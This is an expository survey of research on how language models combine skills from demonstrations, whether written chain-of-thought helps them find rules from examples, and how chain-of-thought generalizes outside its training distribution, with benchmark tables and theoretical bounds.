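Given "* Rich Humble #", a model that only gives opposites (*) writes "Poor Proud", and one that only swaps the words (#) writes "Humble Rich". When Liu and colleagues added demonstrations of opposites, answers like "Poor Proud" became more common, while swapped and correct answers became rarer. These errors suggest that the model learns what * means and applies it to new words, but ignores the #.

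Liu and colleagues suggest that the model matches the query to a demonstration from any of the three tasks, with a probability proportional to the number of demonstrations of each task. If this were exactly right, performance would have fallen much more than it did. With five composite demonstrations, raising k from 2 to 30 cuts their share of the demonstrations from 5 in 9 to 5 in 65. Averaged over the five values of k_c in the experiment, the share falls from 36% to 5%. Llama-13B lost only 7.5 points, so it must often have given the composite demonstrations more weight than their share.

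To find out what the models were matching, Liu and colleagues changed the composite demonstrations in two ways:

| | Composite demonstration | Query | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | * Eager Proud # → Humble Listless | * Rich Humble # | Proud Poor |
| New content | * Accept Low # → ACCEPT LOW | * Rich Humble # | RICH HUMBLE |
| New operators | ( Eager Proud ) → Humble Listless | ( Rich Humble ) | Proud Poor |

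Extra demonstrations of the skills hardly affected accuracy when the operators were new, but still affected it when only the content was new. The models therefore seem to identify relevant demonstrations mostly by their symbols. This is sensible because the symbols define the tasks, but it fails when a model matches a query with two symbols to a demonstration with only one.

Liu and colleagues also compared the outputs of Mistral-7B's attention layers on 100 simple and 100 composite queries. When the task combined opposites and swapping, the outputs for simple queries were about as similar to those for composite queries as to each other. When it combined opposites and past tense, a task with high accuracy, the outputs for the two groups clearly differed. This fits the idea that the model fails when it doesn't distinguish composite queries from simple ones. But the correlation covers only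 two tasks in one model, and the researchers didn't change the attention outputs to see whether the answers changed too.

Showing the intermediate step didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues rewrote the composite demonstrations as short chains of thought, such as "* Rich Humble # → Poor Proud # → Proud Poor". Extra demonstrations of the skills still lowered accuracy. In one case, a model wrote

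* Grow Respect # → Shrink Disrespect # → Respect Grow.

The first step is right. The second should only have swapped the words, giving "Disrespect Shrink", but the model also replaced them with their opposites, which undid the first step. It had divided the problem correctly but then applied both skills in a step that needed only one.

Tagging every demonstration and query as "simple1", "simple2" or "composite" helped some models. With five composite demonstrations, Llama-7B's average accuracy rose from 53.4% to 64.8%, though Llama 2 13B gained only 0.1 points. But extra demonstrations of the individual skills still hurt performance, so the models seem to need more than a label for each demonstration's task.

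### Expanded Chain-of-Thought

Liu and colleagues therefore also marked the step at which each skill belongs. Their method, Expanded Chain-of-Thought, treats a demonstration of a single skill as a composite demonstration with parts missing:

| Demonstration | Step1 | Step2 | Step3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | * Rich Humble # | Poor Proud # | Proud Poor |
| Opposites | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand | ??? |
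| Swapping | ??? | Sad Less # | Less Sad |

The next table gives average accuracy over the nine tasks, with 30 demonstrations of each skill and only two of the composite task:

| Model | No chain of thought | Ordinary chain of thought | Expanded Chain-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 32.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 65B | 63.4% | 64.0% | 75.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
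| Mixtral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58.2% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 70B | 71.3% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| Average of all 12 models | 63.6% | 66.7% | 73.4% |

The expanded format gave the best result for 10 of the 12 models. With it, most models also improved when given extra demonstrations of the skills, though a few small models still scored slightly lower. This is good evidence that many of the errors came from using a skill at the wrong step. But the format specifies how to divide the task and in what order to apply the skills, so the higher scores don't show that a model can work out how to combine them by itself.

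For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the newer models, an ordinary chain of thought raised accuracy by 15 points, and the expanded format added nothing to that gain.

A calculation shows why knowing the steps could matter more in longer tasks. Suppose each step is one of 1,000 possible functions, any two of which differ on more than a tenth of inputs. A learner that treats a two-step task as a single unknown has a million combinations to choose from. With ten steps, it has 10³⁰. The bounds that Liu and colleagues prove give the number of demonstrations sufficient for an error of at most 10%, with 95% confidence:

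| Steps | Composite treated as one task | Demonstrations assigned to steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 168 | 106 for each step |
| 10 | 721 | 122 for each step |

The number grows in proportion to the number of steps in the first case, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps in the second. These bounds apply to an ideal learner that can search through all the functions, and they don't predict how many demonstrations a transformer needs.

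Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, relate the same idea to the Bayesian account of in-context learning. A Bayesian predictor can't select a composite task with a prior probability of zero, but it may still be able to select each step, if the steps themselves were in pretraining. With K steps and N demonstrations, the error is at most

Σ over steps of (β_k e^(−α_k N) + ε_k),

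where α_k measures how clearly the demonstrations identify step k, β_k measures its initial difficulty, and ε_k is the difference between the real model and the ideal predictor. Extra demonstrations reduce the first term, but the errors add up over the steps, so a single unfamiliar step can spoil the result.

Tong and colleagues illustrated this by training Llama 3.2-3B to add six-digit numbers, then giving it plans for adding seven-digit numbers. The model did worse with a plan that itself required seven-digit additions than when it was asked for the answer directly. Like Expanded Chain-of-Thought, the theory assumes that someone has already supplied the plan.

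### Newer models and reasoning models

Nobody seems to have repeated the test with * and # on the leading models of 2026, so it isn't clear whether extra demonstrations of a skill still hurt performance. Llama 3.3's result suggests that a strong model would solve these particular tasks if it could write out the steps. In tests of other composite tasks, reasoning has often helped, but not always.

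The closest of these tests, *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), uses puzzles made of coloured grids, in which an object's shape, colour and neighbour each determine one change. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects might move down, green objects flip over, and objects next to a certain grey one grow. The prompt gives two examples of each change alone and two of each pair of changes, and the query requires all three together. For comparison, other prompts give three examples of the full combination.

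| Model | Full combination shown | Only its parts shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini (low reasoning effort) | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| Small transformer trained on these puzzles | 99.9% | 78.3% |

Of the three general models, the reasoning model o3-mini performed best when the examples showed the full combination and worst when they showed only the parts. In over 30% of its errors, it applied only one of the changes, much as Llama models gave the opposites without swapping them.

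The small transformer had 5.7 million parameters and was trained on about 83,000 puzzles, none of which used the combinations in the test. Its score shows that the demonstrations contain enough information to solve most of the puzzles, and that a transformer can learn to combine changes in this way. The general models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had no such training, so their failure is weak evidence about models of late 2026.

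Reasoning helped more when the skills were familiar. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) used ten-shot prompts for tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author from the book's title. They measured the "compositionality gap", which is how often a model fails the combined task when it gets each step right separately. On four tasks, the gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini, and 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Both reasoning models were limited to 2,000 reasoning tokens, which may have cut off some attempts. Among the Llama 3 models, which answered directly, the gap shrank from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion.

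A model may answer correctly without combining the two steps. When Llama 3 3B gave the Spanish word for an antonym, Khandelwal and Pavlick could usually detect the English antonym in its intermediate layers first, but they found no sign of a film's director there when the model gave the director's birth year. The model may have learned a direct link from films to years.

Some newer models can combine facts without writing out a chain of thought. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) tests this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-step questions right and 34% of the three-step ones, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. These questions rely on facts from pretraining, though, so the model doesn't have to learn any of the steps from the prompt.

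Even unrelated tasks can interfere with one another. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took graduate-level science questions that Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly in all three attempts and put ten of them in one prompt. No question depended on another's answer, yet the model's accuracy was about 7 points lower than when it answered each question alone.

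The likely cause is that models reason less about each question when a prompt contains several. Across the open models, Li and colleagues found that the reasoning per question was roughly proportional to k^(−0.54), where k is the number of questions. With ten questions, each would get about 29% as much reasoning as it would alone. Questions that needed long reasoning were affected most. Some failures on composite tasks may therefore come from too little reasoning about each part, even when the model can work out how the parts fit together.

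*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, November 2026) still describes language models as unreliable at combining familiar skills. It reports better results with software that lets a model divide a long task into familiar pieces and handle each in a separate call.

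## Whether writing out reasoning helps a model find a rule from examples

Writing out the steps often helped models combine skills, but the demonstrations or the format usually showed them the steps. Most prompts with demonstrations contain only inputs and answers, so the model has to find the rule before it can write out how to apply it. In a large 2025 comparison, asking models to reason before answering usually made their answers worse.

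### Altering the reasoning in demonstrations

In an earlier study, *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) used demonstrations that did include reasoning and changed one part of that reasoning at a time, mainly with Google's PaLM-62B. They distinguished symbols (such as the numbers in a maths problem), patterns (such as its equations) and text (the words that connect them). In one demonstration, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each parent, so "5 + 4 = 9". They replaced the numbers with Greek letters, giving "α + λ = π", or with decimals, giving "5.5 + 5 = 10.5".

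The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Task | No reasoning shown | Original reasoning | Placeholders for symbols | Unusual symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 10.1 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 28.2 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 71.1 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 79.7 |
| Calculating dates | 31.6 | 45.2 | 37.4 | 44.5 |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 80.0 |

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also found that the equations didn't have to be correct, although deleting all the symbols removed the benefit. They concluded that worked steps mostly show a model what kind of thing to write, and do little to teach it how to solve the problem. Min and colleagues similarly found that random labels still help.

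The conclusion fits the maths problems best, because PaLM could already add. But placeholders kept only 43% of the benefit on dates, and invented players and activities kept only 38% on sports. None of the four tasks required the model to find an unfamiliar rule.

### Direct answers compared with chain of thought

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested rule-finding in 16 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 8,594 items from nine datasets in which a rule that can be put into words links the inputs to the outputs. They compared a prompt that asked for the answer without any explanation with one that told the model to reason first. Both prompts used the same demonstrations, which contained no reasoning.

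| Dataset | Task | Direct | Chain of thought | Models that did better with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a coloured grid | 10.0% | 7.5% | 2 of 14 |
| MiniARC | The same, with small grids | 17.1% | 10.4% | 0 of 16 |
| 1D-ARC | The same, with a single row | 41.3% | 34.9% | 3 of 16 |
| RAVEN | Complete a row of symbols | 17.3% | 7.4% | 0 of 16 |
| SCAN | Turn commands into actions | 62.8% | 60.0% | 4 of 16 |
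| MiniSCAN | Translate invented words | 20.9% | 17.2% | 3 of 16 |
| COGS | Turn sentences into a formal notation | 19.7% | 14.9% | 0 of 16 |
| SALT | Translate English into an artificial language | 37.7% | 34.2% | 3 of 16 |
| List Function | Transform a list of numbers | 44.6% | 38.8% | 1 of 16 |

Direct answers were on average 5.1 percentage points more accurate than answers given after written reasoning. The gap was about 6.4 points on the four datasets of grids and symbols and 3.7 on the four that use words. Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15 on COGS and List Function, and the gap widened with more demonstrations.

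Two more elaborate reasoning methods did even worse. ReAct, which alternates thoughts with actions, scored 8.0 points below direct answering, and Tree of Thoughts, which here meant imagining a discussion among three experts, scored 9.6 below. Some of these losses probably come from unreadable answers, since every reply had to follow a strict format. With ReAct, for instance, Mistral Small 3 fell from 47.5% to 0% on 1D-ARC.

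### One list of numbers under both methods

In one List Function item, the rule is to keep everything after the first 0. For the query 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93, the answer is 53, 40, 93. A model that answers directly writes only its answer. In a case study, Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 405B to write its reasoning, then a Python function for the rule, then the answer.

It reasoned that the function looks for numbers greater than the one that follows, and keeps the second number of each such pair, skipping zeros. Running its function on the demonstrations and the query gives:

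| Input | Right output | Output of the model's function |
|---|---|---|
| 81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89 | 41, 0, 89 | 18, 41, 89 |
| 43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22 | 22 | 41, 22 |
| 20, 89, 0, 53, 73 | 53, 73 | 53 |
| 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93 (query) | 53, 40, 93 | 89, 21, 53, 40 |

The function fails on all three demonstrations, and checking any one of them would have revealed the error. Yet the model's final answer, 53, 40, 93, was correct, so it can't have come from the function the model had just written.

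### Filler text and reasoning placed first

One possible cause of the harm is that a chain of thought separates the answer from the demonstrations and the query by a few hundred tokens. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had six models write text unrelated to the task before answering. The models recited one to eight Shakespeare sonnets, at about 150 tokens each, or counted down from a number between 50 and 400.

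Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. But on MiniARC and COGS, models did better after filler than after a chain of thought, even when the filler was longer. So the content of the reasoning seems to reduce accuracy more than the added distance does.

They also collected each model's chain of thought, had GPT-4o mini remove any final answer, and placed the rest before the demonstrations. The model then answered directly. Models did much better this way than with ordinary chain of thought, but still worse than with no reasoning at all. The result only partly supports the distance explanation, because removing the final answer could also remove a mistake the model had committed to.

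### Finding the rule and applying it

Zheng and colleagues then tested the two stages separately on List Function and MiniSCAN. One prompt gave the demonstrations and asked only for the rule. The other gave the true rule and asked the model to apply it to the query. They checked the Python functions for List Function by running them, and used Qwen2.5-72B to judge the written rules for MiniSCAN. Qwen2.5-72B's judgments agreed with human ones 97% of the time.

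Finding the rule was consistently harder than applying it. On List Function, a model succeeded at both stages about as often as it answered correctly with chain of thought, as expected if it finds a rule and then follows it. On MiniSCAN, models succeeded at both stages in only 5.32% of cases but answered correctly with chain of thought in 16.65%.

MiniSCAN uses invented words. Some translate into other invented words, and some are instructions:

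| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| schwuen | bleently |
| synieusk | flauw |
| throds | gloiark |
| synieusk glaently | flauw flauw flauw |
| schwuen zoully synieusk | bleently flauw bleently |
| schwuen thrioks synieusk | flauw bleently |

"Glaently" means "repeat three times", "zoully" means "put the second word between two copies of the first", and "thrioks" means "swap". In one item, Qwen2.5-72B wrote that "thrioks" translates as "flauw", but its answer did not include "flauw", and Zheng and colleagues marked it as correct.

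They explain such cases by proposing that a model can reach an answer by two routes. It can write down a rule and follow it (the explicit route), or compute the answer internally without stating a rule, as it does when answering directly (the implicit route). On this account, a chain of thought would do harm by introducing bad rules and by moving the answer further from the demonstrations, which the implicit route depends on. The attention heads that add the extra one in off-by-one addition show that models can use an unstated rule, at least for a very simple task.

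The MiniSCAN percentages are weaker evidence for this than the list example. To count toward the 5.32%, a model had to succeed on two separate prompts, neither of which is the chain-of-thought prompt, and a model might find the rule on one prompt but not another. A wrong rule can also give the right answer. The query in the "thrioks" item was "throds zoully throds thrioks throds glaently". Since "throds" is the only ordinary word, swapping doesn't change the answer, which is "gloiark" six times.

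To measure the two routes, Zheng and colleagues took the items that models got right with chain of thought. Cases where the stated rule was wrong but the direct answer was right were 7.5 times as common as the reverse on List Function, and 3.6 times on MiniSCAN. But a ratio like this can arise without any interaction between the routes. Suppose that, among these items, the direct answer is right with probability d and the stated rule with probability r, independently. The ratio is then

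d(1 − r) / (r(1 − d)).

If d is 0.8 and r is 0.5, the ratio is 4. It exceeds 1 whenever direct answers are right more often than stated rules, and the other tests had already shown that they are. The ratio can't be used to tell which route produced a given answer.

### The first reasoning models

Reasoning models might avoid the problem, since they can propose a rule, test it and try another. Zheng and colleagues compared three reasoning models with four ordinary models that answered directly. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3's chain-of-thought scores from the main experiment.

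| Model | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 24.8% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, direct | 26.7% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct | 23.5% | 20.4% | 23.7% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain of thought | 15.4% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
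| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 30.2% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 18.7% | 13.0% | 8.8% | 13.5% |

The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as many tokens and got equal or worse results. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which have the same number of parameters. R1 only matched V3's direct answers, but it scored twice as high as V3 did with an ordinary chain of thought. Training had evidently made written reasoning much better at these tasks, so there was reason to expect that in later models it would outperform direct answering.

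### Newer models on grid puzzles

Writing out reasoning seems to have helped models find the rules in grid puzzles. In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* listed scores on ARC-AGI-1, the current name of the ARC test. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 60.8% at high effort, while Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which don't reason before answering, scored 5.5% and 4.4%. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 16.5% at about the same cost per puzzle as Grok 3.

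By July 2026, a reasoning model had nearly solved the test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the best score in the 2025 list was 8.6%. There is no score for Opus 5 without reasoning, so these results don't measure how much the reasoning contributed. But the best score from direct answering on ARC in Zheng and colleagues' experiment was 17.3%, and direct answering alone seems very unlikely to have improved so much.

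A correct grid doesn't always mean that the model found the intended rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to give both a grid and a rule for each of 480 simple puzzles from ConceptARC. With the puzzles written as numbers, o3 got 77.1% of the grids right at medium reasoning effort and 68.3% at low effort. People who saw the puzzles as pictures got 73% right.

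The rules differed more. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This fits the demonstrations and gives the right answer to the query, but it depends on the arbitrary numbers that stand for the colours. The models relied on such unintended rules considerably more often than people did. These rules would fail on other rows, so the models were sometimes closer to pattern matching than one would judge from their scores.

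In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, though, the grid followed from the stated rule, so these models seem to rely on their stated rules more than Llama did in the list example. When the models were given the puzzles as images and had no programming tools, their accuracy fell to about 5%. A substantial share of their rules were still the intended ones, so applying the rule was harder than finding it in that setting.

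In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made it harder to succeed with an accidental rule. They tested eight open reasoning models on 1,600 new puzzles they had created, each with three demonstrations and ten queries. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the queries correctly, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

This could mean that the models often found rules that work for only some grids, but mistakes in applying a correct rule could produce the same scores. If a model found the right rule for 70% of the puzzles and applied it correctly 90% of the time, it would get 63% of the queries right, but it would get all ten queries right on only 24% of the puzzles (0.7 × 0.9¹⁰).

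### Where stated rules still lag behind answers

A model may fail to state the right rule because several rules fit the demonstrations. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, ruled out this explanation by giving models 100 or 200 demonstrations that together fit only one rule. Such a rule might be that the answer is "yes" if at least two of three conditions hold: high temperature, low or medium pressure, and low humidity. They tested four models without built-in reasoning, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B.

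The models often predicted new answers accurately but stated the wrong rule, typically by including irrelevant attributes or allowing too many levels. Asking them to reason first didn't reliably help. Training them on stated rules and predictions together did help, and the improvement extended to rules that combine their conditions differently. The gap between the accuracy of predictions and stated rules is partly due to the scoring, which counts a rule with one wrong level as a failure even if it gives the right answer to most queries.

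*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) offers more direct, though slight, evidence of an implicit route in GPT-4o. In a test with 16 possible answers, the model's next-token probabilities favoured the right answer 21.4% of the time, while its written reasoning reached it only 9.0% of the time, little better than guessing. The test used a single prompt template and small samples.

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that reasoning models are worse than non-reasoning models at finding rules, in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gave models transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games with some unusual rules added, and asked for the rules. The models couldn't try moves of their own, as they can in interactive tests. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the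 reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time.

Some of these comparisons are unfair, because the version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had 32 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. But size is less likely to explain why o3 also did worse than GPT-4o. GPT-4o judged whether each rule was right, which may have favoured its own answers.

Jin and colleagues explain the harm with a simple model of how errors build up. If e is the error in the model's current belief, each step of reasoning changes it to

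e_new = (1 − γα)e_old − γε,

where γ is how far the step moves the belief, α is how well the step addresses the problem and ε is random error. A well-aimed step shrinks the old error, while a misdirected one (with α below zero) enlarges it. They conclude that the average squared error first falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer. However, if γ and the distributions of α and ε stay the same and the steps are independent, the equation implies that the average squared error moves in only one direction. A best length therefore requires later steps to be worse in some way than earlier ones.

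Reasoning can also lower accuracy when the prompt already states the rule. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B the definition of a palindrome and four demonstrations. It identified palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it, while Gemma 4 31B did about equally well with and without reasoning. So a lower score with reasoning isn't by itself evidence that a model failed to find the rule.

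*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) found that models that state better rules also tend to give better answers on tasks that combine images and text, such as inferring a hidden arithmetic operation. This is only a correlation, and a generally stronger model might do better at both. Still, it is some evidence that written rules are not just noise, and it is consistent with the improvement from DeepSeek-V3's chain of thought to DeepSeek-R1's.

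## Chain-of-thought reasoning outside its training distribution

The training that improved DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning might have taught it to reason in general, or only to write the kinds of steps in its training data. The difference should show on problems outside the training distribution. Researchers can't tell which is true from De Wynter's slope of −1.4 for chain of thought, because the developers of the models tested haven't published their training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on steps they generate themselves.

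### Letter strings with two operations

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this with a generator of artificial problems called DataAlchemy. Each problem is a string of letters followed by symbols for the operations to apply, in order. One operation rotates every letter 13 places through the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. The other shifts the string one place to the left and moves the first letter to the end. If the query is APPLE with a rotation and then a shift, the chain is

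APPLE → NCCYR → CCYRN.

The model writes NCCYR and the operation that remains, and then gives the answer, CCYRN.

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on such chains. When the test used the same combinations of operations as the training data, the models got 100% of the chains completely right. On new combinations of familiar operations they got 0.01% right, and when one or both operations were new they got none. Separate scores for the written step and the answer show how the models failed:

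| Combinations in training | Test | Right step | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift, rotate | Rotate, shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the model has to shift APPL twice, so it should write PPLA and then PLAP. In training, every query that began with a shift continued with a rotation. The model writes that a shift remains, but then rotates PPLA to CCYN, as it would have in training. Its few correct answers are coincidences. Shifting and then rotating gives the same result as shifting twice for only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, such as ANAN. That is 0.006%, which rounds to the observed 0.01%.

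In the last two rows, by contrast, the steps are wrong but the answers are right. A model trained only to rotate first does so even when the query puts the shift first. The answer is still right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. Order does matter for an operation that reverses the string. When Zhao and colleagues added one, models trained to shift and then reverse scored 0% on reversing and then shifting.

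Models trained on four-letter strings similarly got every string of two, three, five or six letters wrong, and tended to answer with four letters anyway. Asked to apply a rotation and a shift to IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV. Random changes to the query also lowered accuracy, and inserting noise tokens lowered it most. But some of these changes deleted a letter or an operation, which changes the problem as well as its format.

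Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data. These are the percentages of chains that were completely right:

| Test | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations from training | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.5 | 0.01 |
| One or both operations new | 0 | 0 |
| One step, after training on two | 0 | 0 |
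| Three steps, after training on two | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5% noise in the query | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| 30% noise in the query | 1.1 | 0.2 |

They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a sophisticated form of pattern matching that depends on the distribution of the training data, even in larger models.

### What the training data left open

The experiments show that a model can write perfect chains of thought on familiar problems without having learned what the operations mean. They are weaker evidence that models always produce chains of thought this way, because the training did little to encourage more general learning.

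Some of the tests were impossible. If the training data contain only rotations, the symbol for a shift never appears in them, so neither a model nor a person could know what it means. The 0% scores on new operations therefore provide no evidence about reasoning. In other tests, the training data didn't favour the intended answer over the alternatives. When every training query requires a rotation and then a shift, a model can ignore the operation symbols and make no errors in training. When every string has four letters, "write four letters" fits the data as well as "write as many letters as the query has". The fairest test leaves out a single combination, but with three combinations in training, a model can still fit the training data perfectly by memorising what to do for each.

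The recovery after fine-tuning also suggests that the models had learned something reusable. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of the missing operations, at a share of only 0.00015, the models quickly learned to handle them. If this is a share of all four-letter strings, it comes to about 69 examples, far too few for the models to memorise the answers to the rest. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of fine-tuning a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But the quick recovery would also be expected if the models already had most of the parts of a general rule and lacked only the evidence that they should use them.

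In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke raises other objections. He argues that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason, and that applying fixed operations is computation and leaves no room to notice a mistake and try something else. He adds that the paper never compares the models with people, who also do badly outside their fields. Tests on fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters partly address the first objection. The second is stronger, because a reasoning model can write "wait" and go back, while these models had learned to write exactly one intermediate line.

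### The total-variation bound

Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of problems:

Δ = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

If the error on each problem lies between 0 and B, and there are n training examples, then with a probability of at least 1 − γ,

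test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/γ) / 2n).

This is an upper bound, so it allows the error to grow as the test data moves away from the training data but doesn't prove that it will. A model that had learned the general rule would also satisfy the bound.

In these experiments the bound doesn't constrain the error. The combinations in the training data never appear in the test of new combinations, so Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. Strings of five and six letters are both at a distance of 1 from strings of four letters, so the bound can't explain why the models' outputs were further from the truth for six letters than for five. Δ would also be 1 if a model trained on half of all strings and was tested on the other half, which could be an easy test. The proof also wrongly treats the model as if someone had chosen it before seeing the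 training examples. A bound for a trained model needs another term for how flexible the model is.

According to a second theorem, the chance of a correct chain falls exponentially with the number of unfamiliar letters, operations and combinations. But this is almost the same as the theorem's assumption that each unfamiliar item multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one.

### Composing steps that a model learned separately

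A distance between whole problems does not account for the possibility that a new problem consists of familiar steps. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, November 2026) is based on this possibility. The skills to be combined are in the training data, rather than in separate demonstrations as in the tests with * and # described earlier.

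Suppose that a problem takes T steps. Before each step, the model reads the current state (the text that it needs to continue), and then writes k tokens. Let Rᵢ be the model's average loss on step i when all the previous steps are correct, and let B be the largest possible loss on a step. Liang and colleagues prove that

error on the final answer ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T).

The proof starts from the first wrong token the model writes. Everything the model has read before that token matches a correct chain, so the mistake is an ordinary error on a single step. The model writes its most probable token, so if that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token is then at least log 2, or at least (log 2)/k when averaged over the step's k tokens. Multiplying this average by Bk / log 2 gives at least B, which is at least as large as the error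 of the worst possible final answer.

So if the model is accurate on each step, it may solve a problem without ever having seen the whole problem or a complete chain for it. However, the bound is too loose to predict actual scores. With nine steps of 20 tokens and an average loss of 0.01 on each step, the bound is 2.6 times the largest possible error.

Liang and colleagues also ask how many examples a model needs. With n examples of each step, the difference between the losses in training and the true losses, added up over the steps, is at most a term for the model's flexibility plus

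3B√(2T log(4/γ) / n).

This second term is proportional to √(T/n). Analysing each step separately would make the uncertainties add up to a term proportional to T/√n. The term grows more slowly with T because a single model learns all the steps, so examples of one step also help to pin down its behaviour on the others. For nine steps, the term is three times as large as for one step, rather than nine times. In one constructed case, a model that minimises its training loss cannot achieve a better rate than √(T/n). The losses Rᵢ can still add up in proportion to T.

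All of this assumes that the steps in the training data come from the same distribution as the steps in the new problem. If they don't, the bound gains a term for each step, measuring how much a model's loss could differ between the two distributions. A distribution shift therefore matters in this theory too, but only if it affects the steps.

### Atom-Task

To test the theory, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a set of problems called Atom-Task. The problems use strings of six Greek letters and five operations: reverse the string, swap letters in fixed pairs, double every letter, remove consecutive duplicates, and move the first letter to the end. At each step, the model writes the current string and the operations that remain. For αγ with the operations double, reverse and swap, the strings are

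αγ → ααγγ → γγαα → δδββ.

Some models trained only on single steps and others on short chains, with about 5,000 steps in each training set. For comparison, other models learned to give the final answer without writing the steps. The table gives the percentage of 500 new problems that they solved:

| Training data | Writes the steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
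| Single steps | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Three-step chains | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| Three- and five-step chains | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Single steps | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Three-step chains | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| Three- and five-step chains | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

A model that had seen only single steps solved 92% of three-step problems, which is unexpected under Zhao and colleagues' account. A model that had seen only three-step chains solved 79% of nine-step problems.

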